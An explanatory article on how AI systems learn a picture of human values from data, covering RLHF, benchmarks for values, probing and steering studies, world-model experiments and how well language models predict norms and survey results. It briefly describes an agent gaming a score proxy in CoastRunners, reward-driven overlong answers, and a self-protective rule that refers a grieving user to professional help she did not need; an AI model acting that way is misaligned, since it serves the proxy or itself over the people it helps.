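# How AI systems learn a picture of human values from data, and how that picture goes wrong

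## What it means for an AI system to have a picture of human values

AI systems trained on large collections of human data, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict what people do, approve of and want. A system's picture of people is whatever it has learned that lets it make those predictions. The picture matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values, because most current ways of steering a system's behaviour draw on it. Errors in the picture can therefore cause errors in the system's behaviour.

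A request for help with a funeral shows how much a picture of human values has to contain. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her father has died, gives a date, a town and a budget, and asks for a plan. She does not mention that someone has to tell her estranged brother, that her father's religion may rule out cremation, or that a plan headed "cheapest options" would hurt. A sensible friend would know these things or know to ask. Some of this knowledge also varies between families. *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder*, a review of research on grief, cites some data suggesting that cultures and religions differ in how they expect people to express normal grief, and in how long and how intense it is. The woman's wording needs interpretation too. *Choosing One's Words*, a study of indirect speech and humour, points out that a direct remark can be polite in one culture and rude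 in another, so "do whatever you think best" may be an instruction or a courtesy, depending on who writes it.

Developers could try to write all this down as goals and rules, but one of the oldest worries in the field is that they would leave something out. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) traces this worry to Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Writers usually illustrate the problem with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and a real case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. An AI agent trained to maximise its score in the game circled indefinitely, scoring highly but never finishing the race. The score was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stood in for what the designers cared about. Gabriel adds that even when a proxy is almost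 right, the outcome that maximises it can be disastrous.

Rules for conduct have the same weakness in a milder form. Askell and Carlsmith discuss one such rule in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave: "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics." Following this rule with the grieving daughter, who wants a running order and a list of phone calls, might help nobody. They also worry that training a model to follow the rule in such cases would give it a broader tendency to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

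Learning from data was meant to avoid this problem. If people cannot state what they want but can recognise it, a system might infer the goal from their behaviour or from their judgements of examples. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the main technique of this kind, that the technique emerged primarily as a method for problems that are hard to specify, and that people often cannot express their individual preferences.

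### How training builds the picture

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict how books, news articles, code, forum threads and other text continue. The model can learn about people from this text without anyone labeling it with values. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story that a pretrained Claude model completed. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, and David writes a lukewarm one. They argue that continuing such a story well requires modeling what each character believes and wants.

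A base model is the model from which further training starts, usually one that has only been pretrained. Base models are awkward to use for answering questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

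Those later stages are post-training. In the recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, and which Lambert treats as canonical, post-training has three steps:

1. Instruction tuning. The model goes on predicting text, but now only on carefully made examples of questions and good answers, until it reliably answers in that format.
2. Training a reward model. People compare alternative answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, usually a copy of the instruction-tuned one, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a single number for quality. (The standard formula for turning comparisons into scores, the Bradley–Terry model, comes with assumptions of its own.)
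3. Reinforcement learning. The language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system in this way to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. Instruction tuning gives the model answers to imitate word by word, whereas RLHF grades whole answers, so it can teach the model that one reply to the daughter is kinder than another without anyone defining kindness. But the reward model is itself a second picture of people, drawn from whichever comparisons the developer happened to collect, and it will score a funeral plan even if no rater ever saw one. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". The CoastRunners score was also a proxy, though people's judgments shape this one.

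Current models still follow this outline, but developers now combine RLHF with training on tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and training towards written principles. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it pretrained Claude Opus 5 and then post-trained it towards the values in Claude's constitution. It also said that it engages crowd workers for tasks including "preference selection".

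Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds to what a model learns in pretraining. Marks and colleagues hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Lambert accepts the related view that light post-training draws out abilities already latent in the base model, but he doubts that this will hold for the heavier post-training that leading developers now use. By his figures, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model, and he expects reinforcement learning's share to keep growing. How much post-training adds affects whether one should look for the source of an error in the pretraining text or in the post-training feedback.

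### Four things that can come apart

Describing an AI system as "learning human values" conflates four things, each of which can differ from the one before it: what people value, what they say and choose, what the system predicts about them, and what the system's behaviour promotes.

- People's words and choices can misrepresent what they value. The daughter wants the plain service her father would have liked, and orders the expensive coffin because her aunts are watching.
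- The system can mispredict the words and choices. Her family wears white and gives no speeches, and the system, trained mostly on accounts of other people's funerals, expects black suits and a eulogy.
- The system's behaviour can promote something other than what it predicts people want. Asked outright, it would predict that a bereaved person prefers a short reply, and it sends four pages because raters tended to score long answers higher.

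People do not always choose what they value. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of someone who clicks on a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values. People's choices can also differ from what they say they prefer. Economists call the preferences people report "stated preferences" and the preferences their choices show "revealed preferences". *Alignment Revisited* (2025) summarises the usual finding that stated preferences lean towards ideals and socially desirable answers, while context and trade-offs constrain revealed preferences.

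Language models show a similar mismatch between the values they endorse in the abstract and the options they pick in concrete scenarios, but its size depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared forced choices between two options with formats that allowed a neutral answer. Letting models stay neutral on the abstract questions filtered out weak preferences and brought the two rankings much closer together. When models could stay neutral in the concrete scenarios instead, many of them consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to about zero or below. A figure for any of these gaps is partly a fact about the questionnaire. (Whether systems act on the values they can correctly report is a dispute in its own right.)

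Success at one step is therefore weak evidence of success at the others. A system could correctly predict every coffin purchase in the daughter's town next year and still have no picture of what the buyers cared about.

### Error against which benchmark

An AI system's picture of people is distorted when it differs from a stated human benchmark, and the term has no meaning without one. If a survey finds that 40 per cent of a town approves of open coffins and a system predicts 70 per cent, the system is wrong by 30 percentage points. That error applies only to that town and to the question as the survey worded it.

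Much of the research on aligning AI with human values does not say what those values are or whose they are. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 per cent did not specify whose values they meant. These percentages should be treated with caution. The sample consists of papers that cite four well-known works, all close to the preference-learning tradition, which would bias it toward preferences. Annotators agreed about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is modest when most answers are "no". The study also found that 53 per cent of papers treat values as static, but annotators agreed on that question only 51 per cent of the time. The finding that most papers do not specify whose values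 they mean is harder to dismiss, since annotators agreed on that in about 80 per cent of cases.

There are several possible benchmarks for human values, and the choice matters because they give different results. Averages are the easiest to compute, but if half of a congregation wants an open coffin and half finds the idea unbearable, the average is indifference, which is no member's view. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, describes newer benchmarks that test whether a language model reproduces the spread of moral opinion in a population rather than a single answer. Even an accurate spread doesn't show what an individual user values. If the daughter's town is evenly split, the assistant still can't tell from that which side she is on.

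A benchmark of people's first answers will also differ from a benchmark of their considered ones. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, which are the real object of interest, so a recorded preference can change when the person's reasoning does. A model can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) objects that most moral benchmarks check only the verdict, and it also compares the reasons that models and people give. For example, a model might agree that the brother should get an invitation because leaving him out risks a lawsuit. It would get full marks for the verdict but would probably give the family bad advice on the next question.

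*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* collected ratings from different societies of how appropriate particular behaviours are in particular situations. The relative ranking of behaviours was similar enough across societies that the study treats the worldwide average as a meaningful set of global norms. But norms also varied between societies and, as the title says, became more permissive over time. A global benchmark is therefore defensible for ranking behaviours, but much less so for judging whether a given behaviour is acceptable in a particular local situation. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that local judgments can appear universal when researchers don't specify the population.

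Much alignment research assumes that an AI system should do what a person would do in its place. Chen and Xie (2026) dispute this in *The Alignment Target Problem* because people do not always judge humans and AI systems alike. For example, people may accept a few improvised words about a dead man from his cousin, but the same words might offend them if they came from an AI system.

### What alignment could aim at

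Choosing a benchmark for a prediction leads to the further choice of what the system should act on. Gabriel describes six candidates and finds a problem with each.

A system could follow *instructions*, but it might then take them too literally, which is the Midas problem. It could follow the *intentions* behind them, which requires a good grasp of language and culture and still fails when the intention is misinformed or harmful. It could serve *revealed preferences*, which it infers from people's behaviour. But behaviour provides little evidence of what people want in situations that researchers rarely observe, such as emergencies (Gabriel's example). People also choose things that harm them, hold preferences about how others should live, and lower their hopes to fit their circumstances. *Informed preferences*, those a person would have if rational and well informed, remove some of these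 errors. However, nobody can observe them directly, and a well-informed person can still want something cruel.

The last two candidates are not defined by what the person wants. *Interests* are what is objectively good for someone, such as health, security and close relationships. Gabriel thinks people disagree about these less than one might expect. But theft can be in a person's interest and still be wrong, and knowing people's interests is not enough to decide how to weigh one person's good against another's. *Values*, in his sense, concern what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel favours this option, which can combine the others, leaving people free to direct the system within limits that protect third parties. He thinks the two hardest questions are which principles to use and who chooses them, and this option raises both.

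Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead aligning a system with standards suited to its social role. The people affected would negotiate these standards, and the system would answer to them much as a funeral director answers to the norms of the trade as well as to the client. In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith combine several of Gabriel's candidate alignment targets. They reject "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" and define helpfulness partly as care for people's "deep interests and intentions".

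None of these targets can be derived from data alone. Gabriel makes the old argument that facts about what people do or believe cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do, because people could be mistaken. A developer who learns values from examples still has to decide whose examples count and whether to leave out those of cruel or fanatical people. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly separates three problems: deciding on a target, finding out what people want, and keeping up as the target changes. More data helps mainly with the second. If the assistant correctly predicts that the aunts would like the daughter's girlfriend to sit at the back of the chapel, someone still has to decide whether she should sit there.

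## How training on text produces a picture of people, and how researchers examine it

In pretraining, a language model's only task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It acquires a picture of people because having one improves its predictions.

### Why predicting text rewards a picture of people

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is zero if p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. This process strengthens computations that improve the predictions, whatever their subject.

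Suppose the training text includes an email to a funeral director that reads, "The imam can come on Thursday. We would like my father to be buried." A model that didn't use the word "imam" when predicting the last word might give "buried" and "cremated" a probability of 0.5 each, for a penalty of one bit (using base-2 logarithms). Islam forbids cremation, so a model that used "imam" as evidence of the family's religion could give "buried" a probability of 0.99, for a penalty of about 0.015 bits. Training therefore favours a model that uses clues about who is writing.

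Training also favours keeping track of what the writer wants. If she has already asked about prices twice, her next question is more likely to be about a plain coffin than a horse-drawn hearse. If the thread continues with the director's answer and her response, the model has to predict whether she thanks him or complains about a sales pitch, which depends on what someone in her position would approve of. Forums, reviews and advice columns contain many exchanges like this, in which one person does something and others write what they think of it.

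But the penalty depends only on the words. If two people would write the same words for different reasons, distinguishing between them doesn't lower the model's penalty until those reasons lead to different words. Any shortcut that works on the training text also lowers the penalty, even if it fails elsewhere. Good predictions alone therefore don't show what the model has learned, and researchers have developed several ways to find out.

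### Reading and changing a network's internal numbers

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates the list layer by layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the list has 3,584 entries. The list at a given layer is the token's activation. Much research on values assumes that a concept such as morality corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations, with activations lying further along it when the text expresses the concept more strongly.

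The simplest way to find such a direction is to take the difference of means. Researchers collect sentences that have a property and sentences that lack it, record the activation x for each sentence, and compute

d = (mean of x over sentences with the property) − (mean of x over sentences without it).

Dividing d by its length gives a direction of length one, d̂. The inner product d̂ · x then scores any new sentence on the property. Researchers can instead train a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts a label from activations.

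A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the network's activations while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation, x′ = x + αv. Ablation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction, x′ = x − α(d̂ · x)d̂, where α = 1 removes that part and α = 2 reverses it.

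For example, if activations have two entries and average (3, 1) for sentences with the property and (1, 1) for those without it, then d = (2, 0) and d̂ = (1, 0). A new sentence with activation (2.5, 4) scores 2.5. Ablation moves it to (0, 4), double ablation moves it to (−2.5, 4), and steering by d with α = 1 moves it to (4.5, 4). If these interventions change the network's answers about the property but not its answers about unrelated matters, the direction probably helps cause the answers about the property. The direction's label may still be wrong, because any other average difference between the two groups of example sentences also ends up in d.

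### Moral judgments that leak into other judgments

People can recognise that a sentence is grammatical even when it describes something vile. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models also distinguish moral from grammatical quality. They wrote 17 scenarios, ranging from donating a kidney to planning a massacre, and put each into four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, producing 68 sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently. One group of native English speakers rated the sentences for morality and another rated them for grammar, both on a scale from −10 to +10, with 41 raters per item. Seven models rated the sentences for both morality and grammar on the same scale.

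The researchers then repeated the exercise for economic value. They placed an object in each scenario, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on the wrist of the kidney donor's nurse, and asked the models to rate how much the object was worth.

| | Grammar ratings with morality ratings | Price ratings with people's morality ratings | Price ratings with actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .05 | – | – |
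| GPT-3.5 | .58 | .46 | .31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .46 | .73 | .24 |
| Gemma-2 9B | .33 | .37 | .26 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | .17 | .25 | .37 |
| GPT-4o mini | .12 | .00 | .48 |
| Gemini 2.0 | .08 | −.04 | .41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | .07 | – | – |

The table gives correlations. On grammar, GPT-3.5, Qwen and Gemma differed significantly from people, and the other four models did not.

Qwen rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, though the sentence has no errors. It gave 9.29 to "I used my retirement saving to fund clean water projects in drought-stricken villages", which has one ("saving" for "savings"). People don't show this pattern. They gave 8.21 for grammar to an error-free sentence about selling counterfeit cancer medication and 8.88 to one about donating a kidney. Qwen's score for the sentence about abandoning children is close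 to the −3.71 that people gave to "I donating my kidney save a stranger's life."

The three models' moral judgments distorted their answers to other questions, but grammar hardly affected their morality ratings, which closely followed people's (correlations of .91 to .97). So the models could have passed a test of moral judgment despite this distortion.

The price result is harder to interpret, because Cho and colleagues compared the models with retail prices and did not ask people to price the objects in the scenes. People, too, might undervalue a clock on the wall of someone selling fake medicine. Still, the correlation between Qwen's ratings and price fell from .78 when the model was shown the objects alone to .24 when it was shown them in the scenes.

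To look for a cause, the researchers computed difference-of-means directions for morality, grammar and economic value from 48 separate pairs of examples each. In Qwen, the sentences' positions along the morality and grammar directions correlated by as much as .75. Ablating the morality direction improved the grammar ratings and raised the correlation between price ratings and actual prices from .20 to as much as .55. Moral information had therefore been interfering with both judgments. But the ablation also reduced Qwen's agreement with people on 464 other moral scenarios from .92 to .68, so it would be a poor permanent fix for a system that also has to make moral judgments.

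That drop is also the best evidence that the direction is related to morality. The contrasting examples alone would not establish this, because a direction computed from them could partly track technology. The good deeds include carrying strangers out of a burning building and hiding a hunted child, while the bad ones involve nanobots, an engineered virus and a deepfake.

Entanglement also appeared in the activations of the base models, before any instruction tuning, so pretraining alone can produce it. In Qwen's middle layers it was about equally strong before and after instruction tuning, while in Gemma and Mistral its strength differed significantly between the two versions. Cho and colleagues suspect that entanglement arises partly because people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and bargains alike, and that post-training adds to it when raters mark an answer as better without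 saying in what way. They did not test either explanation.

### Trained-in values, prompted values and concrete events

A model can express a value because training gave it that tendency or because a prompt tells it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, investigated whether the same internal machinery is at work in both cases. They used the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges ten basic values, such as benevolence, power and security, in a circle with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. (Surveys based on this theory are a separate way of comparing models with people.)

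The researchers took 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots and had models answer them, once without a system prompt and once with one that named a value to hold. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each value, the difference between the two groups' mean activations gave a "trained-in" direction for the answers without a system prompt and a "prompted" direction for the answers with one. The two directions overlapped at every layer but were far from identical.

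To see what the trained-in and prompted directions each contribute, Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B along them and gave it Schwartz's questionnaire, which uses a six-point scale. In English, the trained-in directions raised scores for the target values by 1.86 points on average and the prompted ones by 2.44. After the researchers removed the part that each direction shared with its counterpart, the trained-in remainder raised scores by only 0.23 points and the prompted remainder by 1.31. These effects are probably overstated, since the researchers used the same questionnaire to choose the layer and strength of the steering. When the model instead answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers out of 10, the two remainders had nearly equal effects (0.48 and 0.52, averaged over five languages).

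The part that the trained-in and prompted directions share seems to carry most of the meaning. Plotted in two dimensions, the shared directions for the ten values formed a rough circle like Schwartz's, while the parts that differed did not. Steering with trained-in directions produced more varied wording than steering with prompted directions, which tended to make the model repeat keywords. Answers steered towards achievement, for example, were full of "achievement", "growth" and "goals". The difference between prompted and trained-in directions was similar across all ten values, which suggests that it reflects instruction-following more than any particular value. If so, a test that instructs a model to hold a value partly measures how well the model follows instructions. The lay summary of *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* similarly tells developers that training and prompting are not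 simple substitutes.

A model's picture of values is of little use if the model can't connect those values to concrete events. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether six open models with up to 9 billion parameters make this connection. They used their own list of ten values, including curiosity, equality, courage and rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones, and the models explained each sentence in their own words. GPT-4o then scored every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value, and the researchers trained linear probes to predict those scores from the models' activations.

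These probes were trained only on abstract discussion, but they also responded to stories. One story, which never uses the word "curiosity", describes children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. In all six models, the probe for a value responded more strongly to stories about that value than to stories about other values. The probes therefore track something more general than vocabulary. But GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the probes track curiosity as GPT-4o labels it. Three newer models broadly agreed with the probes' scores for the stories, but this doesn't show that the scores match human judgment.

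Steering along the probe directions changed the models' judgments about whether a story involved a value and their choices between two actions, but not their judgments of abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as "stable anchors". A more mundane explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that the models were already nearly certain about the abstract descriptions, so steering had little room to change those judgments, whereas the researchers had removed such clear-cut cases from the concrete tests.

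These three teams looked inside only open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. The ratings of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no entanglement, so larger or newer models may not have the same faults. But ratings alone can't show what is happening inside those models.

### Good predictions from a wrong inner model

Finding a direction for equality or courage in a model does not show that its picture of people is coherent. Nobody has a correct description of human values to compare that picture with, so researchers have turned to simpler worlds that they can describe correctly.

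Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained three transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E", with no map. One model was trained on shortest routes, one on approximately shortest routes and one on random wandering. All three did very well by ordinary measures. Nearly 100 per cent of their next turns were legal, probes could usually recover the taxi's current intersection from the models' activations, and 97 per cent of the routes produced by the shortest-route model were the shortest.

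However, legal moves are weak evidence that a program tracks the state of the board. To show why, the researchers imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high. Any column is a legal move until it is full, so a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

They therefore devised a stricter test of whether a model allows the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The model trained on wandering routes scored 0.50 out of 1, and the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. A map reconstructed from the wandering-route model's output contained impossible streets and flyovers. When the researchers forced detours by replacing 1 per cent of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn it ranked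 lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 6 per cent. Language models showed a similar gap on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on the test of whether it allowed the same continuations from equivalent starting points.

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas challenged part of this conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They looked inside the wandering-trained model and found that it had a map and used it. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they found a direction in the model's activations that let them identify the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the direction for its current intersection and adding the direction for another. For 94 per cent of the intersections they could test, the model's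 next move matched the new position in more than half of the trials.

The model failed to locate itself reliably on the map. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so their directions overlap and the network can confuse a weak signal for one intersection with the signal for another. The signal for the taxi's position weakened sharply when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such positions made up 5.4 per cent of the total in one of the tests but only 0.1 per cent under training conditions. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the success rate on detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. This supports their explanation, though more than a quarter of the routes still failed.

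Their defence does not extend to the two models trained on efficient routes. With the same method, they could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections in the model trained on shortest routes and 17 per cent in the one trained on approximately shortest routes. The type of data seems to matter a great deal, although the random-wandering dataset was also the largest, with 4.7 billion tokens against 120 million for shortest routes. Random wandering covers streets and mistakes that efficient drivers avoid. By analogy, text in which people mostly follow convention might teach a model little about what they would want when convention gives no answer, but nobody has shown that the analogy holds.

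Changes to the model and its training objective help too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the taxi experiment with a 48-layer network, as deep as the original model trained on wandering routes but much narrower, and found that adding depth improved results substantially, while adding width made almost no difference. Its test routes required no more planning ahead than the training routes, so that planning failures would not be mistaken for gaps in the model's map. Beckmann and colleagues later examined a model trained with that paper's method, which also trains the network to predict its own next internal state. They recovered 95 per cent of the street connections they tested from it, compared with 82 per cent from an ordinarily trained model of the same size.

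A second experiment by Vafa's group shows how a model can learn just enough to predict the next step. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues took models trained on moves in the board game Othello and retrained them to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but even the wrong ones often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. In the taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same exits have similar directions. They argue that this grouping is useful because confusing two such intersections still produces a legal turn. A model of people could similarly confuse two clients who both write "do whatever you think best", one as an instruction and one out of politeness, and that mistake would do more harm.

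The same 2025 study trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, the researchers retrained it on a small share of the true forces on the planets and had it predict the rest. They then searched for the formula that best fit its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, but not on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

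In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the original model failed largely because of its training set-up. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this poorly. Using a simpler simulation, they supplied coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the model received. With 100, the network's activations encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's account of planetary motion, but encoded the forces less well. With only two, the result was reversed, and a probe could recover the Newtonian forces with an R² of about 0.999.

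These results come from linear probes, so they show that the forces can be read from the network's activations, but not whether the network uses them to compute the orbit. They do show that a model can have a coherent picture of orbits without having learned Newton's law. Liu and colleagues also found that the ellipse-fitting model made more accurate long-range predictions, so a developer choosing between the two models on predictive accuracy would have rejected the one that had learned the forces.

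## How accurately language models predict norms and choices

Researchers can compare a model's predictions about people with what people say and do, even without knowing what happens inside the model. Models do very well on some of these tests, especially when predicting average opinions. They are less accurate at predicting people's choices and how much a message or policy will change people's answers.

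### Everyday norms

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive result, which concerns etiquette. The study paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. It had 555 Americans each rate 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for every scenario. The model's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and no participant's ratings came as close to the group averages. When its estimates were rounded to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, GPT-4.5 was still more accurate than 553 of the 555 people. With the same rounding, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 96 per cent of participants.

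The comparison favours the models because they estimated an average, while each person gave an opinion. If half of a group rates eating on a bus at 3 and the other half rates it at 7, the average is 5. Every person is then off by 2 points and a model that answers 5 is exactly right, even if everyone in the group knows that opinion is split. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is less a personal preference than an estimate of a shared norm. This is more plausible for fighting in church than for eating on a bus. They acknowledge that a direct comparison would ask people to predict the average too, and leave that to future research. The result does show that the models predict the average American view of everyday behaviour very well.

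A model can also have a small average error and still be far off on some scenarios. GPT-4.5 estimated a rating of 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72 on average. The three newer models were much closer on that scenario, but Claude Sonnet 4 rated reading in class 5.74 points below people's average of 7.89. All four models shared other errors. The table gives people's average rating for four scenarios and how far each model's estimate was above or below it.

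| | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.39 | +2.46 | +2.89 | +1.46 | +1.96 |
| Running at a football game | 4.55 | +3.22 | +1.14 | +3.30 | +1.97 |

Strimling and colleagues suspect that books and films contain too many romantic scenes in cinemas, and that the models' answers reflect the bad associations of the word "mumbling" rather than the fact that it is the considerate way to talk during a film. They did not test these explanations. The models' errors overlap well beyond these four scenarios. Across all 555, the errors of any two models correlated at between .29 and .60. Chance error in the human averages would produce some correlation, because the researchers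 compared every model with the same averages, but that error was typically only about 0.3 points, too small to explain most of the overlap. A developer who uses one model to check another's social judgment may therefore miss mistakes that both models make.

Accuracy on familiar questions may not carry over to new ones. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The rewording significantly reduced the agreement between models' ratings and people's, though the size of the drop varied by model.

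### Survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and measure the treatment effect, which is the difference between the groups' average answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4 simulate the participants' answers. The predicted effects correlated at .85 with the real ones, matching or exceeding the accuracy of human forecasters.

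Ashokkumar and her colleagues published a later version in *Nature* in 2026, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained high for experiments whose results were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so remembered answers can't explain it. The model's forecasts combined with people's were more accurate than either alone.

However, the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary on the *Nature* study that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Correlations don't measure this kind of error. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is still a perfect 1. The model's predictions would help identify the best message, but they would be a poor guide to whether any of the messages is worth using. GPT-4's correlations were also lower on a second archive of 15 megastudies, large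 experiments that each test many interventions at once, although pooled expert forecasts did about equally well there.

An earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), found a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses when it used GPT-4 in place of the participants in 154 psychology and management experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects, but only 47 per cent of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Only 19 per cent of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size.

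Simulated participants also produce effects where people show none. The review *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a later version of the same project, in which up to 83 per cent of effects that were not significant in people were significant in models. One likely reason is that simulated participants differ too little from one another. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that synthetic survey respondents can make an answer look nearly universal. If everyone within each group answers alike, even a trivial difference between the groups will pass a significance test.

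The predictions discussed so far are of averages or differences between averages. Some researchers instead build a "digital twin" of a particular person by giving a model that person's interview transcripts or earlier survey answers. Hullman and colleagues describe a project with 1,000 twins, which reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. For example, if a person repeats 80 per cent of their answers and their twin matches 68 per cent, the twin scores 85 per cent. But a twin can score well by giving the answers most people would give. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports for *Science News* on a newer study, which found that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the individuals they represent.

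### Choices between gambles

Psychologists and economists have long studied choices by offering people gambles, because expected value provides a clear benchmark for rational choice. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone can take $5 for certain or a 60 per cent chance of $10. The gamble's expected value is 0.6 × $10 + 0.4 × $0 = $6, so a person who always maximises expected value would take it, but many people would prefer the $5.

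Such departures from the rule are systematic. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked in 1979. In one, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a certain $500 more and a 50 per cent chance of $1,000 more. Most people take the certain $500. In the other, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a certain loss of $500 and a 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Most people gamble. In both questions, the safe option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. A system that predicts people's choices from the final amounts alone will therefore get at least one of the questions wrong.

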